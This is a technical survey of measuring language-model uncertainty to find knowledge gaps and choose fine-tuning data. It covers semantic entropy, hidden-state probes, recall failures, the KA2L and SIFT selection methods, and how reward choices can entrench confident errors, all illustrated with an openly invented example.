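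E(C) = −(1/n) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ zᵢₜ,

where i runs over the answers in the group, Tᵢ is the number of tokens in answer i, and zᵢₜ is the logit of its token t. Lower energy means a more reliable answer.

On questions with unanimous answers, where semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.5, semantic energy had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 across two models and two question sets. That is better than chance, but a developer who used such a score to rank the 650 sure answers in the invented pool would still find many correct answers among those ranked most uncertain.

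### Detecting confident errors from hidden states

A model's hidden states can contain information about whether an answer is correct that is not apparent from the words the model chooses. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Confidence Manifold* using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Each question comes with correct and incorrect answers. They had a model read a question together with one of its answers, saved the hidden state at the last token, and trained a logistic regression on these states to predict whether the answer was correct. They tested the regression on questions that were not used to train it.

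For Qwen2-7B, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.58, while the hidden-state probe reached 0.94. Across the four models on which Cho and colleagues compared the two methods, semantic entropy scored between 0.55 and 0.60 and the probes between 0.80 and 0.94. Such a gap is plausible for popular misconceptions, because a model that has read the same false claim many times will repeat it consistently, so its output shows little sign of doubt.

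The gap was specific to misconceptions. On three ordinary question sets, asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true gave an AUC of 0.93 to 0.95. A method that compares each answer's hidden state with the averages for correct and incorrect answers scored 0.91 to 0.97. The probes were also tested on an easier task than a developer would face, because the researchers supplied the answers instead of letting the model choose them.

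Tan and colleagues' results are closer to that task. Their probes classified the models' own greedy answers. On self-consistent errors, they had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same set, and 0.69 to 0.79 when they came from different sets. Cho and colleagues found a larger drop. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on other sets, so some were worse than guessing. Training on several sets raised the average on held-out sets to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models. A developer should therefore be wary of a ready-made error probe unless it was trained on varied questions, preferably including some from the developer's own pool.

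A second model can supply some of the missing evidence. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues used this by having a second model read the first model's answer and training another probe on the second model's hidden states. They then combined the two probes' scores:

score = (1 − λ) × score from first model + λ × score from second model,

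choosing λ on separate validation questions. On self-consistent errors, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93 when training and test questions came from the same set. In a comparison of four second models, the best was a larger one from a different family. Even a second model with 3 billion parameters helped a 7-billion-parameter model slightly.

### Sure, wrong and able to answer correctly

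A model can make a confident error on a fact it has learned. To find such errors, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, kept only questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, with both greedy decoding and sampling. They then put the same questions after an unrelated introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, two students called Alice and Bob prepare for a hard test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. The researchers collected the questions that the model now got wrong and measured its certainty using token probabilities and semantic entropy.

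The threshold between "certain" and "uncertain" was the one that best distinguished wrong answers from right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were still on the certain side. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, seemed to make the problem worse. The base version of Mistral-7B gave about a fifth of its errors a probability of at least 0.5, while the instruction-tuned version gave about a fifth of its errors at least 0.9. The problem was no smaller in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model than in one with 9 billion.

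Simhi and colleagues compared the errors that Llama made with certainty after each of the two introductions. On trivia questions, the two sets overlapped by 27%, versus less than 4% for randomly chosen errors, so the high-certainty errors weren't random noise. But the introductions were meant to provoke mistakes, so the 10% to 40% is a share of provoked errors and is weak evidence of how often such errors occur in normal use.

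Suppose a model correctly answers "Varno" whenever someone asks plainly where Teodora Lisk was born, but answers "Vienna" with high probability when a child asks the same question for homework. Adding the birthplace to the training data would give the model a fact it already has but can't reliably access across different conversations. Uncertainty would be low on both versions of the question, so measuring it on either one would not reveal the problem.

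### Questions with several good answers

False alarms are the opposite mistake, where the model looks unsure but no fact is missing. Ambiguous questions are the standard example, though clear questions with many correct answers may be a better example in practice. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 sets of three related questions to compare the two kinds. In each set, one question has a single correct answer, one accepts any of several (such as naming one of the two main factions in the English Civil War), and one leaves out too much detail for anyone to answer without asking for clarification.

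In tests of 16 uncertainty measures on five models, questions with several valid answers raised the scores. This happens because a model that knows N equally good answers and gives each the same probability has an entropy of log N, which is 0.69 for two answers and 2.30 for ten. A model that knows ten desert animals therefore gets the same score as one that makes ten different, equally likely guesses about Lisk's birthplace.

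Ambiguous questions usually had the reverse effect. The models almost never asked what the question meant. They settled on one interpretation and answered it fairly consistently, so their uncertainty scores were lower than on questions they got wrong. It is therefore not typical for a model to split its answers between Tbilisi and Atlanta when asked for the capital of Georgia. Similarly, *MAQA* (2024) found that uncertainty scores lost more of their ability to predict errors on questions with several answers than on ambiguous ones.

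Both types made errors harder to predict. Goloburda and colleagues measured how much accuracy improves when one discards the most uncertain answers, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored 0.59 on questions with one correct answer, 0.43 on questions with several, and 0.44 on a mix of ambiguous and single-answer questions. The easiest remedy is to fix the questions before measuring uncertainty. Goloburda and colleagues had a language model rewrite each multiple-answer question so that only one answer fitted, and then had people check the result. A developer can do the same with training questions, though the checking takes time.

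Filtering out ambiguous questions automatically is harder. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models rarely mention ambiguity unprompted, but can recognise it when asked to judge a question. But when Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) asked three models directly about ambiguity in *From Answers to Interpretations*, the AUROC for detecting it was between 0.52 and 0.67 on three datasets.

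Nahum and colleagues prompt a model for possible clarifications of a question. For a question about when *The Office* ended, these might specify the British or the American series. A model then groups the clarifications by meaning and estimates how likely each interpretation is. The entropy of those probabilities is the ambiguity score. Earlier methods also generate an answer to each clarified question and compare the answers. Nahum and colleagues argue that this mixes ambiguity with gaps in the model's knowledge. A model that has learned only one series' end date might give that date for both, which hides the ambiguity. It might also answer two equivalent clarifications differently, which makes a clear question look ambiguous.

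Leaving out the answers reduced the number of generated tokens by a factor of 4 to 26 and raised the average AUROC from 0.61 to 0.63. A filter with an AUROC of 0.63 would still remove many sound questions and leave many ambiguous ones, but it could be worth combining with other evidence. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that an ambiguity signal helps predict errors from uncertainty scores, though its method needs training questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear.

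### Facts the model has stored but does not recall

The costliest false alarms may come from recall failures, because they look exactly like gaps. Calderon and colleagues measured how common they are with WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. A model answers each question eight times, and a second model grades the answers. The grade for a question q is

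g(q) = number correct / (number correct + number incorrect).

Two of the ten questions test whether the model's weights hold the fact, which the paper calls encoding. One has the model complete the original passage, and the other ends the same passage with a question. A fact counts as encoded if the grade is above 0.5 on at least one of them. The model has to answer without producing intermediate reasoning first, so that it can't work the answer out from other facts.

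Another four questions test knowledge and give no passage. Two follow the direction of the source and two reverse it, each in two wordings. For a passage about Lisk, a direct question would ask where she was born and a reverse one which botanist came from Varno. A fact counts as known only if the grade is above 0.5 on all four. The remaining four questions are multiple-choice versions. Testing knowledge both with and without thinking gives five profiles:

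| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models and graded more than four million answers. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them when answering without thinking. If a model has encoded 95% of a set of facts and fails to recall 30% of the set, at least five in six of its failures concern facts it has encoded. Even an uncertainty score that found every failure would therefore be a poor guide to what the model has never learned.

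A fact's obscurity affected recall more than storage. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% from the popular pages but only 63.3% from the obscure ones. The direction of the question also affected recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the direction of the source and 74% when it was reversed. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models seem to have stored the link in both directions but had trouble producing the answer in the reverse direction.

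Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models designed to reason had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most a fifth of the facts they had not encoded. This difference is good evidence that thinking mainly helps a model reach what it has stored, since the facts involve a single step and leave little to deduce. Even with thinking, the strongest models failed on 11% to 12% of all the facts.

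The size of the gap between storage and recall depends partly on the definitions. A fact counts as encoded with one success out of two, but as known only with four out of four. By this standard, a model that always gives Lisk's birthplace correctly but can't name a botanist from Varno doesn't know the fact. A developer whose users ask only the direct question would count fewer failures. The passages might also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess from the preceding text.

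### Beyond Wikipedia

WikiProfile is close to a best case for storing facts. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training text, many other sites repeat its contents, and even its least-visited pages cover subjects that someone considered notable. Calderon and colleagues also left out facts that change over time, and acknowledge that their results may not hold for other kinds of text.

If no training text included a private fact, such as a company's current product codes or a hospital's internal dosage rules, the weights can't contain it, and a model can at most guess from general patterns. The same is true of events after the model's training data ends. A wrong answer on these questions almost certainly reflects a real gap, however confident the model is, and a developer hardly needs an uncertainty score to find it. Confident errors are a particular danger here because a model may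 have learned an older version of the fact and may, for example, consistently give last year's dosage.

Specialist facts that are public but rare fall in between. Some will be in the weights but hard to recall, and others will have appeared too rarely for the model to retain. WikiProfile can't show how many are in each group, but a developer who has the specialist documents can estimate this by running WikiProfile's completion test on a sample of them.

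The share of encoding failures depends on the model as well as the subject. Within the Gemma 3 family, it fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion. Developers often fine-tune models of roughly these sizes because they are cheaper to train and run. Real gaps are common in these models even on Wikipedia facts, so the 95% to 98% found in the strongest models would be a poor guide to them.

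### Checking the selection

The simplest protection against confident errors is to look up a random sample of the answers the model is sure about. In the pool of 1,000, a developer who checks 65 of the 650 sure answers should find about 15 errors. With a sample that small, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 13% to 33%, but even at 13%, the model would be sure of about 85 wrong answers. If the errors in the sample cluster in one topic, the developer can check every answer on that topic.

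A developer could also use a few dozen labels from such a sample to start training a probe suited to the pool. With GPT-2, a small early model, Cho and colleagues needed only 25 labelled answers to get 90% of the AUC that their method reached with all the data. That was still only 0.69, and the labels came from TruthfulQA, so a developer should test the probe on further answers before relying on it.

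Comparing the model's confident answers with those of a second model finds more of the errors. Suppose the second model repeats 15 of the 150 confident errors, close to the overlap that Tan and colleagues found, and disagrees with 50 of the 500 confident correct answers. Including every disagreement would then add 185 answers to the list, 135 of them errors. That share is about the same as in the original list, where 250 of 350 were errors. It would be lower for facts so obscure that the second model is mostly guessing, since it would then disagree with many more of the correct answers.

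Rephrasing a question helps distinguish a failure to recall a fact from a gap in the model's knowledge. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and asked them again with different wordings, instructions and sampling settings, none of which added information. For 62% of the errors, at least one attempt produced the correct answer. For 36%, none did, and for the remaining 2%, the model never answered correctly but said at some point that it was uncertain. About ten paraphrases were enough to classify the errors stably. They recommend trying rephrasing before supplying a model with outside knowledge.

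However, a single success is weak evidence. Among the errors that Kim and colleagues counted as recoverable, the typical question was answered correctly for only about 13% to 17% of its 30 paraphrases. If a question has few plausible answers, such as which country a village is in, some of those successes could be lucky guesses. These occasional successes also help to explain an apparent conflict with Calderon and colleagues, who found that wording made no significant difference to recall. They compared average performance on two styles of question, and rewording can leave the average unchanged while individual questions go from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

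Rephrasing a question can expose a recall failure only after the developer has looked up the correct answer to compare with. Rephrasing can also improve the uncertainty measurement before the lookup. Sampling ten answers from ten wordings takes about as much compute as sampling ten from one, and it may reveal that a seemingly confident answer depends on the wording. The errors that Simhi and colleagues found are a reason to vary the surrounding conversation as well.

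Asking the model again with thinking gives similar evidence. If it reasons its way to "Varno" after failing to give it directly, it probably has the fact already. Calderon and colleagues found that models designed to reason were correct more consistently when they used thinking. A developer could therefore rerun the 350 unsure questions with thinking before paying annotators, and prioritize those where the answers still disagree. This takes extra computation for every question and may drop some errors from the list, because a model can reason its way to the same wrong answer every time.

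Another option is to have a language model read the conflicting answers and explain why they differ. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers per question and kept the questions with an entropy above 0.89. An auxiliary model then classified the cause of the disagreement as an ambiguous question, a knowledge gap or both. For example, when they asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, some answers named Robert Borden, who served until July, and others named Arthur Meighen, who took over that month. The model had both facts, so the disagreement came from the ambiguous question rather than a knowledge gap.

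No correct labels existed for the source of each disagreement, so Nan and colleagues checked the diagnoses indirectly, by clarifying every question and measuring how far the uncertainty fell. For Llama-3-8B on a set with many ambiguous questions, it fell by 37% where the diagnosis was ambiguity and by 24% where it was a knowledge gap. Ambiguity should show the larger fall, and it did, but the difference is modest. If the diagnoses were accurate, clarifying a question should reduce uncertainty only a little when the model lacks the answer.

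When the diagnosis included a knowledge gap, the auxiliary model also named the missing fact or concept, which could help a developer decide what to look up. Nan and colleagues tested this on difficult physics and chemistry questions by searching the web for the named concept and adding a short passage to the question. GPT-4o's accuracy on the uncertain physics questions rose from 30% to 72%, while Llama-3-8B's rose only from 28% to 35%. The passages helped, though a passage found by searching for the original question might have helped too. In a manual check of 40 questions, the models still got 23 wrong even with the passage, mostly through faulty logic or calculation, which added facts would not fix.

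The quality of the diagnosis depends on the model making it. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) found that weaker models struggle to identify the source of uncertainty and tend to attribute it to the question. A small model diagnosing its own answers might therefore discard real knowledge gaps as ambiguity. When Nan and colleagues used Llama-3-8B for both answering and diagnosis on the same question set, uncertainty fell by 28% for ambiguity and 21% for knowledge gaps, so its diagnoses separated the two even less clearly. The method also relies on disagreement between answers, so self-consistent errors never reach the auxiliary model.

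## Choosing training examples by uncertainty

Choosing training questions by uncertainty is useful only if it works better than training on the same number of questions chosen another way. Researchers studied how to choose training examples long before large language models, under the name active learning. The model starts with many unlabelled examples and picks the ones people should label, so that it learns more from fewer labels. One widely used rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the examples on which the model's current predictions are least certain.

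Uncertainty sampling scores each example separately, so it tends to pick near-duplicates. Suppose a pool contains six wordings of the question about Teodora Lisk's birthplace. A model that hasn't learned the answer has high uncertainty on all six, so all six are selected, taking five places that could have gone to other facts. Several wordings can be useful in training, but a developer can write them from one answer without paying an annotator to find "Varno" six times.

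The rule also favours ambiguous examples. Osband and colleagues showed how this affects BERT, an early language model with just over 100 million parameters, on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. At each training step they drew 40 examples at random and trained on the four with the highest scores. When the score was the disagreement between an epinet's predictions, BERT needed on average half as many labels to match the accuracy it reached with the full training set and no prioritisation. When the score was the entropy of the predicted labels, or the gap between the two most probable labels, BERT never matched that accuracy on one of the main tasks. Osband and colleagues explain that these simpler scores pick noisy examples, which teach the model little. An epinet trained on randomly chosen examples did much worse, so the saving did not come from the extra network alone.

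Drawing 40 random candidates probably also helped with near-duplicates, because two wordings of one question would rarely appear in the same draw. But in one GLUE task, a model judges whether one sentence entails another, and every labelled pair helps it judge other pairs. Filling knowledge gaps is different, because learning that Lisk came from Varno doesn't help a model work out where Darwin was born.

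### Selecting text that adds something new

*Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues, 2024) addresses redundancy among training examples. It fine-tunes a model separately for each prompt, just before the model responds, on a few related texts from a large collection. Such texts are usually chosen by their similarity to the prompt. In the paper's example, the prompt is a question about Michael Jordan's age and number of children. The two most similar sentences give his age and his date of birth, so the second adds almost nothing and the model learns nothing about his children. The paper's method, SIFT, picks one sentence about his age and one about his children.

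SIFT represents each text by an embedding, a list of numbers scaled to length one, and measures the similarity of two texts by the inner product of their embeddings. After some texts have been selected, the remaining uncertainty about the prompt x* is

σ²(x*) = k(x*, x*) − vᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹v,

where k(x*, x*) is the prompt's similarity to itself, which is 1, v lists the similarity of each selected text to the prompt, K contains the similarities of the selected texts to one another, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. At each step, SIFT adds the text that makes σ² smallest. The matrix K prevents double counting, because two texts that resemble each other explain the same part of the prompt.

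Suppose the prompt about Jordan has a similarity of 0.8 to each of two sentences about his age and 0.6 to a sentence about his children. The two age sentences have the same embedding and zero similarity to the sentence about his children. With λ = 0.01, the value used in the main experiments, the uncertainty starts at 1 and falls to 0.37 after the first age sentence. Adding the second age sentence would lower it only to 0.36, while adding the sentence about his children would lower it to 0.01. A search for the most similar texts would choose the second age sentence because it is more similar to the prompt.

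Hübotter and colleagues tested SIFT on the Pile, a large, varied text collection, by measuring how well GPT-2 predicted test passages after training on 50 selected texts. Selecting the texts with SIFT reduced the prediction error to 73.5% of its level before this training. Selecting the most similar texts reduced it to 78.3%, and uncertainty sampling among the 200 most similar texts reduced it to 80.2%. Training 50 times on the single most similar text raised the error to 133.3%. With 1,000 candidates, SIFT took less than 5% longer than an ordinary similarity search.

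However, SIFT can't find knowledge gaps. Its uncertainty depends on embeddings from a separate model, and it starts at 1 for every prompt, whether or not the model being trained knows the answer. SIFT would be more useful after a developer has found a gap, for choosing documents that cover different parts of the missing knowledge. But Hübotter and colleagues show that the uncertainty can't fall below a floor set by the collection. For example, no selection method can supply Lisk's birthplace if none of the documents mention it.

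### KA2L step by step

KA2L, a method by Yin and colleagues, first uses the model's own answers to label a sample of questions, about 10,000 in their experiments. For each question, the developers save the model's hidden state at the last token in every layer and calculate the semantic entropy of several sampled answers.

Next, they label each question 1 (unknown) if its entropy H is above a threshold and 0 (known) otherwise. They pick the threshold that minimises the average of (H − label)² over all questions. A label of 1 gives a smaller error than a label of 0 whenever H is above 0.5, so the threshold is about 0.5 nats for any set of questions. With ten sampled answers, a question therefore counts as known if at least nine agree, and an eight–two split is almost exactly at the threshold.

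The developers then train a small neural network on each layer's hidden states to predict the label, and keep the one that does best. On trivia questions, the chosen network's AUROC for separating known from unknown ones was between 0.81 and 0.91 across nine models, 0.02 to 0.07 higher than a linear semantic entropy probe's. The network then sorts the rest of the pool without further sampling.

If the pool yields too few unknown questions, KA2L can generate more. It trains a second language model, T5, to reconstruct questions from their hidden states. It then adds random noise to the hidden state of an unknown question and uses T5 to turn the result back into text. In one example, a question about which player has won the most Champions League titles became "Which team has won the most trophies in the European cup 2017?" The new question concerns a different fact, so it needs its own answer.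 KA2L adds it to the training set without checking that the model being fine-tuned is unsure about it.

Finally, annotators, a web search or a stronger model supply the answers, and the developers fine-tune the model with LoRA. Yin and colleagues tested this with nine open models, mostly of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and three question sets. TriviaQA and NQ-Open contain general questions, while MedMCQA contains medical ones. They trained each model on five different selections from each set, 135 runs in all. The scores for Llama-3.1-8B are typical of the stronger results:

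| Training examples | MedMCQA | NQ-Open | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.34 | 3.49 | 5.67 |
| 5,000 known | 23.29 | 32.56 | 43.14 |
| 5,000 unknown | 29.96 | 44.94 | 49.23 |
| 5,000 unknown and 5,000 known | 30.17 | 45.15 | 49.78 |
| 5,000 unknown and 5,000 generated | 30.54 | 44.29 | 49.56 |
| 10,000 unknown | 36.55 | 58.84 | 63.38 |

The scores are ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer, in the same order. A score of 100 is a perfect match.

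Yin and colleagues conclude that KA2L halves the cost of annotation and training, because 5,000 unknown examples did about as well as the mixed set of 10,000. But they built the mixed set so that half its examples were known. The share of work saved by leaving out known questions roughly equals their share of the pool, so a developer whose pool is 20% known should expect to save about 20%. The benefit of training on unknown examples instead of known ones also varied between models. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.24 after training on known examples and 32.30 after training on unknown ones.

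### Whether the gains come from new facts

Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B scored only 2.34 on MedMCQA, but it may have known more medicine than this score suggests, because ROUGE-L penalises extra words and a correct answer can score badly. In the usual version of the measure, if the reference answer is "Varno", the six-word answer "Teodora Lisk was born in Varno" scores 29, and a correct answer of 40 words scores about 5. Wrong answers can also score well. "Vitamin D deficiency" scores 67 against a reference answer of "vitamin B12 deficiency".

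Training on 5,000 known examples raised the score to 23.29. These examples contain few new facts, because the model already answered them consistently, but they teach it to give short answers in the style of the references. They account for 21 of the 34 points between the untrained model and the best result. Unknown examples added at most another 13 points. Some of this gain could also come from learning the format, if the unknown questions tend to have longer or more technical answers and the test contains similar ones.

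Strangely, the remaining gain shows no sign of levelling off as unknown examples are added. In a separate comparison, Yin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 examples drawn at random from the mixed set, of which about 2,500 must have been unknown. Including that run, the MedMCQA score was 23.35 with no unknown examples (averaged over repeated runs), 26.67 with about 2,500, 29.96 with 5,000 and 36.55 with 10,000. Every thousand unknown examples added about 1.3 points. On TriviaQA, the second 5,000 unknown examples added more than twice as much as the first.

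This would be surprising if the test covered facts that were not in the training data. A model can learn the answer format from a few thousand examples, after which more examples should help less and less. Steady growth would make sense if many of the test questions were about the same facts as the 10,000 unknown examples, since each batch of training would teach the model the answers to more of the test. The results for the generated questions, which are mostly about other facts, fit this explanation too. Adding 5,000 of them changed Llama's scores by less than a point, though that could also be because the questions were poorly formed. Yin and colleagues don't describe how they drew the test questions, so the overlap remains a guess.

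If the training and test questions overlap, the model learned to give the trained answers, perhaps only in their original wording. If they don't, the scores are not direct evidence that the model filled any of the selected gaps. Testing for that would require asking about the selected facts in new wordings and separately scoring a matched group of unknown facts that were not selected. An average over one test set can also hide losses among facts the model already knew. This is one reason these results need not contradict Gekhman and colleagues' finding that training on unknown facts can do harm.

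### Three groups, three kinds of training data

In *Know More, Know Clearer*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) keep the facts a model already knows. They sort facts into three groups and create different training data for each. They began with 110,000 questions from three datasets, NQ, HotpotQA and 2WikiMQA. Questions in the last two often require combining several facts. They sampled 16 answers to each question, then gave a language model the sampled answers, the correct answer, the share of samples that were right and the average uncertainty, and asked it to choose a group.

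A fact counts as mastered if about 80% or more of the answers are right, missing if about 20% or fewer are, and confused in between. Both limits can move by ten percentage points, and the pattern of answers decides borderline cases. Because the sorting uses correct answers as well as uncertainty, it can catch confident errors. For example, sixteen wrong answers of "Vienna" would have an accuracy of 0, which points to the missing group, although the instructions describe that group as scattered guesses or highly uncertain answers. The developer must have all 110,000 correct answers before sorting begins.

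For each question, a language model then picks out the important names and concepts and writes a search query, and the system retrieves five passages from Wikipedia. What happens next depends on the group:

| Group | New training questions |
|---|---|
| Missing | Two to four simple questions about basic facts and definitions in the passages |
| Confused | Usually one clearer version of the question, plus one to three smaller questions that lead to the answer |
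| Mastered | One or two questions about related facts |

If the model didn't know Lisk's birthplace, the new questions might ask where she was born, who she was and where Varno is. If the model were confused about her birthplace, one question might specify that she was the nineteenth-century botanist and another might ask which city she worked in, so that the model learns to distinguish Vienna from Varno.

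This produced about 153,500 training examples for Qwen2.5-7B. Chen and colleagues tested the model on eleven question sets, without access to documents, and scored it by accuracy instead of shared wording. Its average accuracy was 25.76% before training, 27.98% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of examples, and 29.15% after targeted fine-tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding figures were 30.91%, 34.69% and 36.52%. (A later stage, which trains the model to match its confidence to its accuracy, raised the averages much further.)

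For Qwen, most of the advantage of targeted training over ordinary fine-tuning came from 2WikiMQA, which also supplied training questions. Accuracy there rose from 28.83% to 36.90%. The average advantage across the other ten sets was only about half a percentage point, with almost none on NQ, another source of training questions. A rival method that trained Qwen on data from a much larger model reached 35.73% on 2WikiMQA, so sorting facts into groups isn't necessary for most of that gain. Llama's improvement was spread more evenly, but targeted training did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on PopQA (26.60% versus 29.43%), one of the sets where the untrained models did worst.

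Small gains on the other eight sets are expected, because the training questions came from only three sets and the facts learned from those won't help answer questions in the others unless the facts overlap. The average therefore measures general improvement in answering questions more than how many of the selected gaps the training closed.

Chen and colleagues left out each group in turn to find out which ones mattered. Qwen's average was 29.04% without the mastered facts, 28.23% without the confused ones and 28.38% without the missing ones. Practising and extending mastered facts added very little, which supports skipping them to save money. Confused facts mattered about as much as missing ones, and the difference is too small to rank the two groups. The model sometimes answers questions about confused facts correctly, so many of its errors on them are probably recall failures, and clearer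 questions may have made the stored facts easier to recall. Well over half of each loss again came from 2WikiMQA.

The experiment also does not show how much the sorting contributed, because targeted fine-tuning differed from ordinary fine-tuning in its retrieved passages and newly written questions as well. A stricter comparison would retrieve passages and write new questions in the same way for every fact, regardless of its group. If that worked as well as targeted fine-tuning, the developer would not need to sample the 1.76 million answers that the sorting required.

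### Uncertainty, measured error or chance

In the invented pool of 1,000 questions, the model gets 400 wrong. Selecting by uncertainty yields 350 questions, and looking up their answers uncovers 250 errors. With random selection, annotators would have to look up about 625 answers to find as many. Selecting by measured error means looking up all 1,000 answers and keeping only the 400 questions the model got wrong, including the 150 it got wrong confidently. That is 2.5 answers per error, the same as for random selection, so selecting by measured error saves training time but no annotation, unless the developer already has the answers.

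In this pool, choosing examples by uncertainty saves researching 275 answers but requires generating about 10,000. This is worthwhile if researching one answer costs more than generating about 36 short ones, which should nearly always be true when people do the research.

Finding more errors doesn't guarantee better training, though. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Under the Curve*, compared several kinds of selection on mathematics problems with known solutions. To measure uncertainty, they interrupted the model's reasoning after every token, calculated how unsure it was of the final answer at that point and added up the results. (For an answer of several tokens, the calculation supplies all but the last token of the correct answer, so it isn't free of labels.) To measure error, they had the model attempt each problem four times, dropped the problems it always or never solved,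 and kept those with the lowest success rates. They trained two models on 5,000 problems chosen in each way and tested them on a mathematics competition. The best version of each model scored as follows:

| How the problems were chosen | 8-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 77.0% |
| Longest | 58.2% | 77.3% |
| Lowest success rate | 54.3% | 77.7% |
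| Highest uncertainty | 58.9% | 78.2% |

Selecting by uncertainty did best, but it beat random selection by only one or two percentage points. Part of that gain may have come from length, because uncertainty summed over all tokens tends to be higher for longer reasoning. Choosing the longest examples, which requires no measurement of the model, gave the smaller model most of the same benefit.

We can conclude little about facts from the poor result for measured error, because Zhu and colleagues followed a common practice and dropped the problems the model never solved. A developer who wants to fill knowledge gaps would keep exactly those problems. Their data also show that four attempts are too few to identify such problems reliably. In a separate test on 198 science questions, the model got 44 wrong in all of its first four attempts, then got 9 of those right at least once in the next four.

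Random selection did even better in *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026), which compared it with five measures of how difficult an example is for a model, such as the probability the model gives the correct answer. These measures are closer to measured error than to uncertainty. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about common sense, random selection was consistently competitive and often the best. Almost all the difficulty measures required training the model on the full set first, and one required doing so twice, which defeats the purpose of choosing a smaller set.

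Pandia and colleagues think that the difficult examples were too alike. They clustered the training examples by their hidden states and measured how closely each selection matched the full set's spread across the clusters. Random selections always matched best, and closer matches tended to give higher accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. They then made as many clusters as they needed examples and took one example at random from each. This did about as well as random selection on the three narrow sets and usually better on a broad mixture of instructions. Training on 5% of that mixture chosen this way gave 62.6% accuracy on a general knowledge exam, compared with 61.2% for random selection and 62.2% for the whole mixture. Taking the hardest example from each cluster instead did not help.

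These results apply only partly to facts. A varied sample of common-sense questions can represent the rest because they all exercise the same skill. Learning some people's birthplaces doesn't teach a model other people's, so a developer still has to find out which ones the model lacks. Coverage matters for facts because some kinds are much harder for models than others, and a list ranked purely by uncertainty may consist mostly of birthplaces. A limit on the number of questions per topic would easily prevent this. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (2025) similarly criticises an earlier method that would use its whole labelling budget on the most uncertain tasks.

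Another safeguard is to choose part of the list at random. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) scored examples by how much they were expected to improve a model, then compared taking only the top scorers with taking half the examples from the top and half at random. The mixture worked better in three of five instruction-training setups, and the top scorers alone worked better in the other two. For filling gaps, a random half would waste many examples on answers the model already knows. A random tenth would waste far fewer and still turn up some confident errors.

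Developers can reduce the compute needed for scoring by using a smaller model. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses GPT-2 with several LoRA adapters instead of several copies of a large model. That may be enough to find noisy or uninformative instructions, but it is a poor way to find gaps in a larger model's knowledge. GPT-2 lacks many facts that the larger model knows, so its uncertainty would select many questions the larger model can already answer. A probe on the larger model's hidden states avoids this problem and takes modest compute. Training KA2L's classifiers and sorting the pool took about five hours on one data-centre GPU, compared with 20 hours for the question generator. The generator barely changed Llama's scores.

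## Where the training answers come from

After the developer selects questions and attaches answers to them, training makes the model more likely to give those answers, whether or not they are true. Suppose a model answers the question about Teodora Lisk's birthplace with "Vienna", which is false, half the time, "Varno" 30% of the time and "Prague" 20% of the time. *PretrainRL* (2026) traces factual errors to this pattern, in which a false answer has a high probability and the true answer has a low one.

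In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, each answer gets a numerical reward, and training shifts probability towards the answers with the highest rewards. A simple version of the update multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A developer who has looked up the birthplace can give "Varno" a reward of 1 and everything else 0. This raises Varno's probability from 0.3 to 0.3 × 2.718 / 1.515 = 0.54, where 1.515 is the total before rescaling. A developer who hasn't looked it up might reward whichever answer the model gives most often. That would raise Vienna's probability from 0.5 to 0.5 × 2.718 / 1.859 = 0.73.

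| Answer | Before training | After rewarding the verified answer | After rewarding the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varno (correct) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Vienna | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Prague | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

A second round of rewarding the most common answer would bring the probability of Vienna to 0.88 and that of Varno to 0.07. Semantic entropy would have fallen from 1.03 to 0.45 nats, and KA2L counts a question as known when its entropy is below about 0.5. The model would now be confident in its wrong answer about Lisk, so the next round of selection would skip the question.

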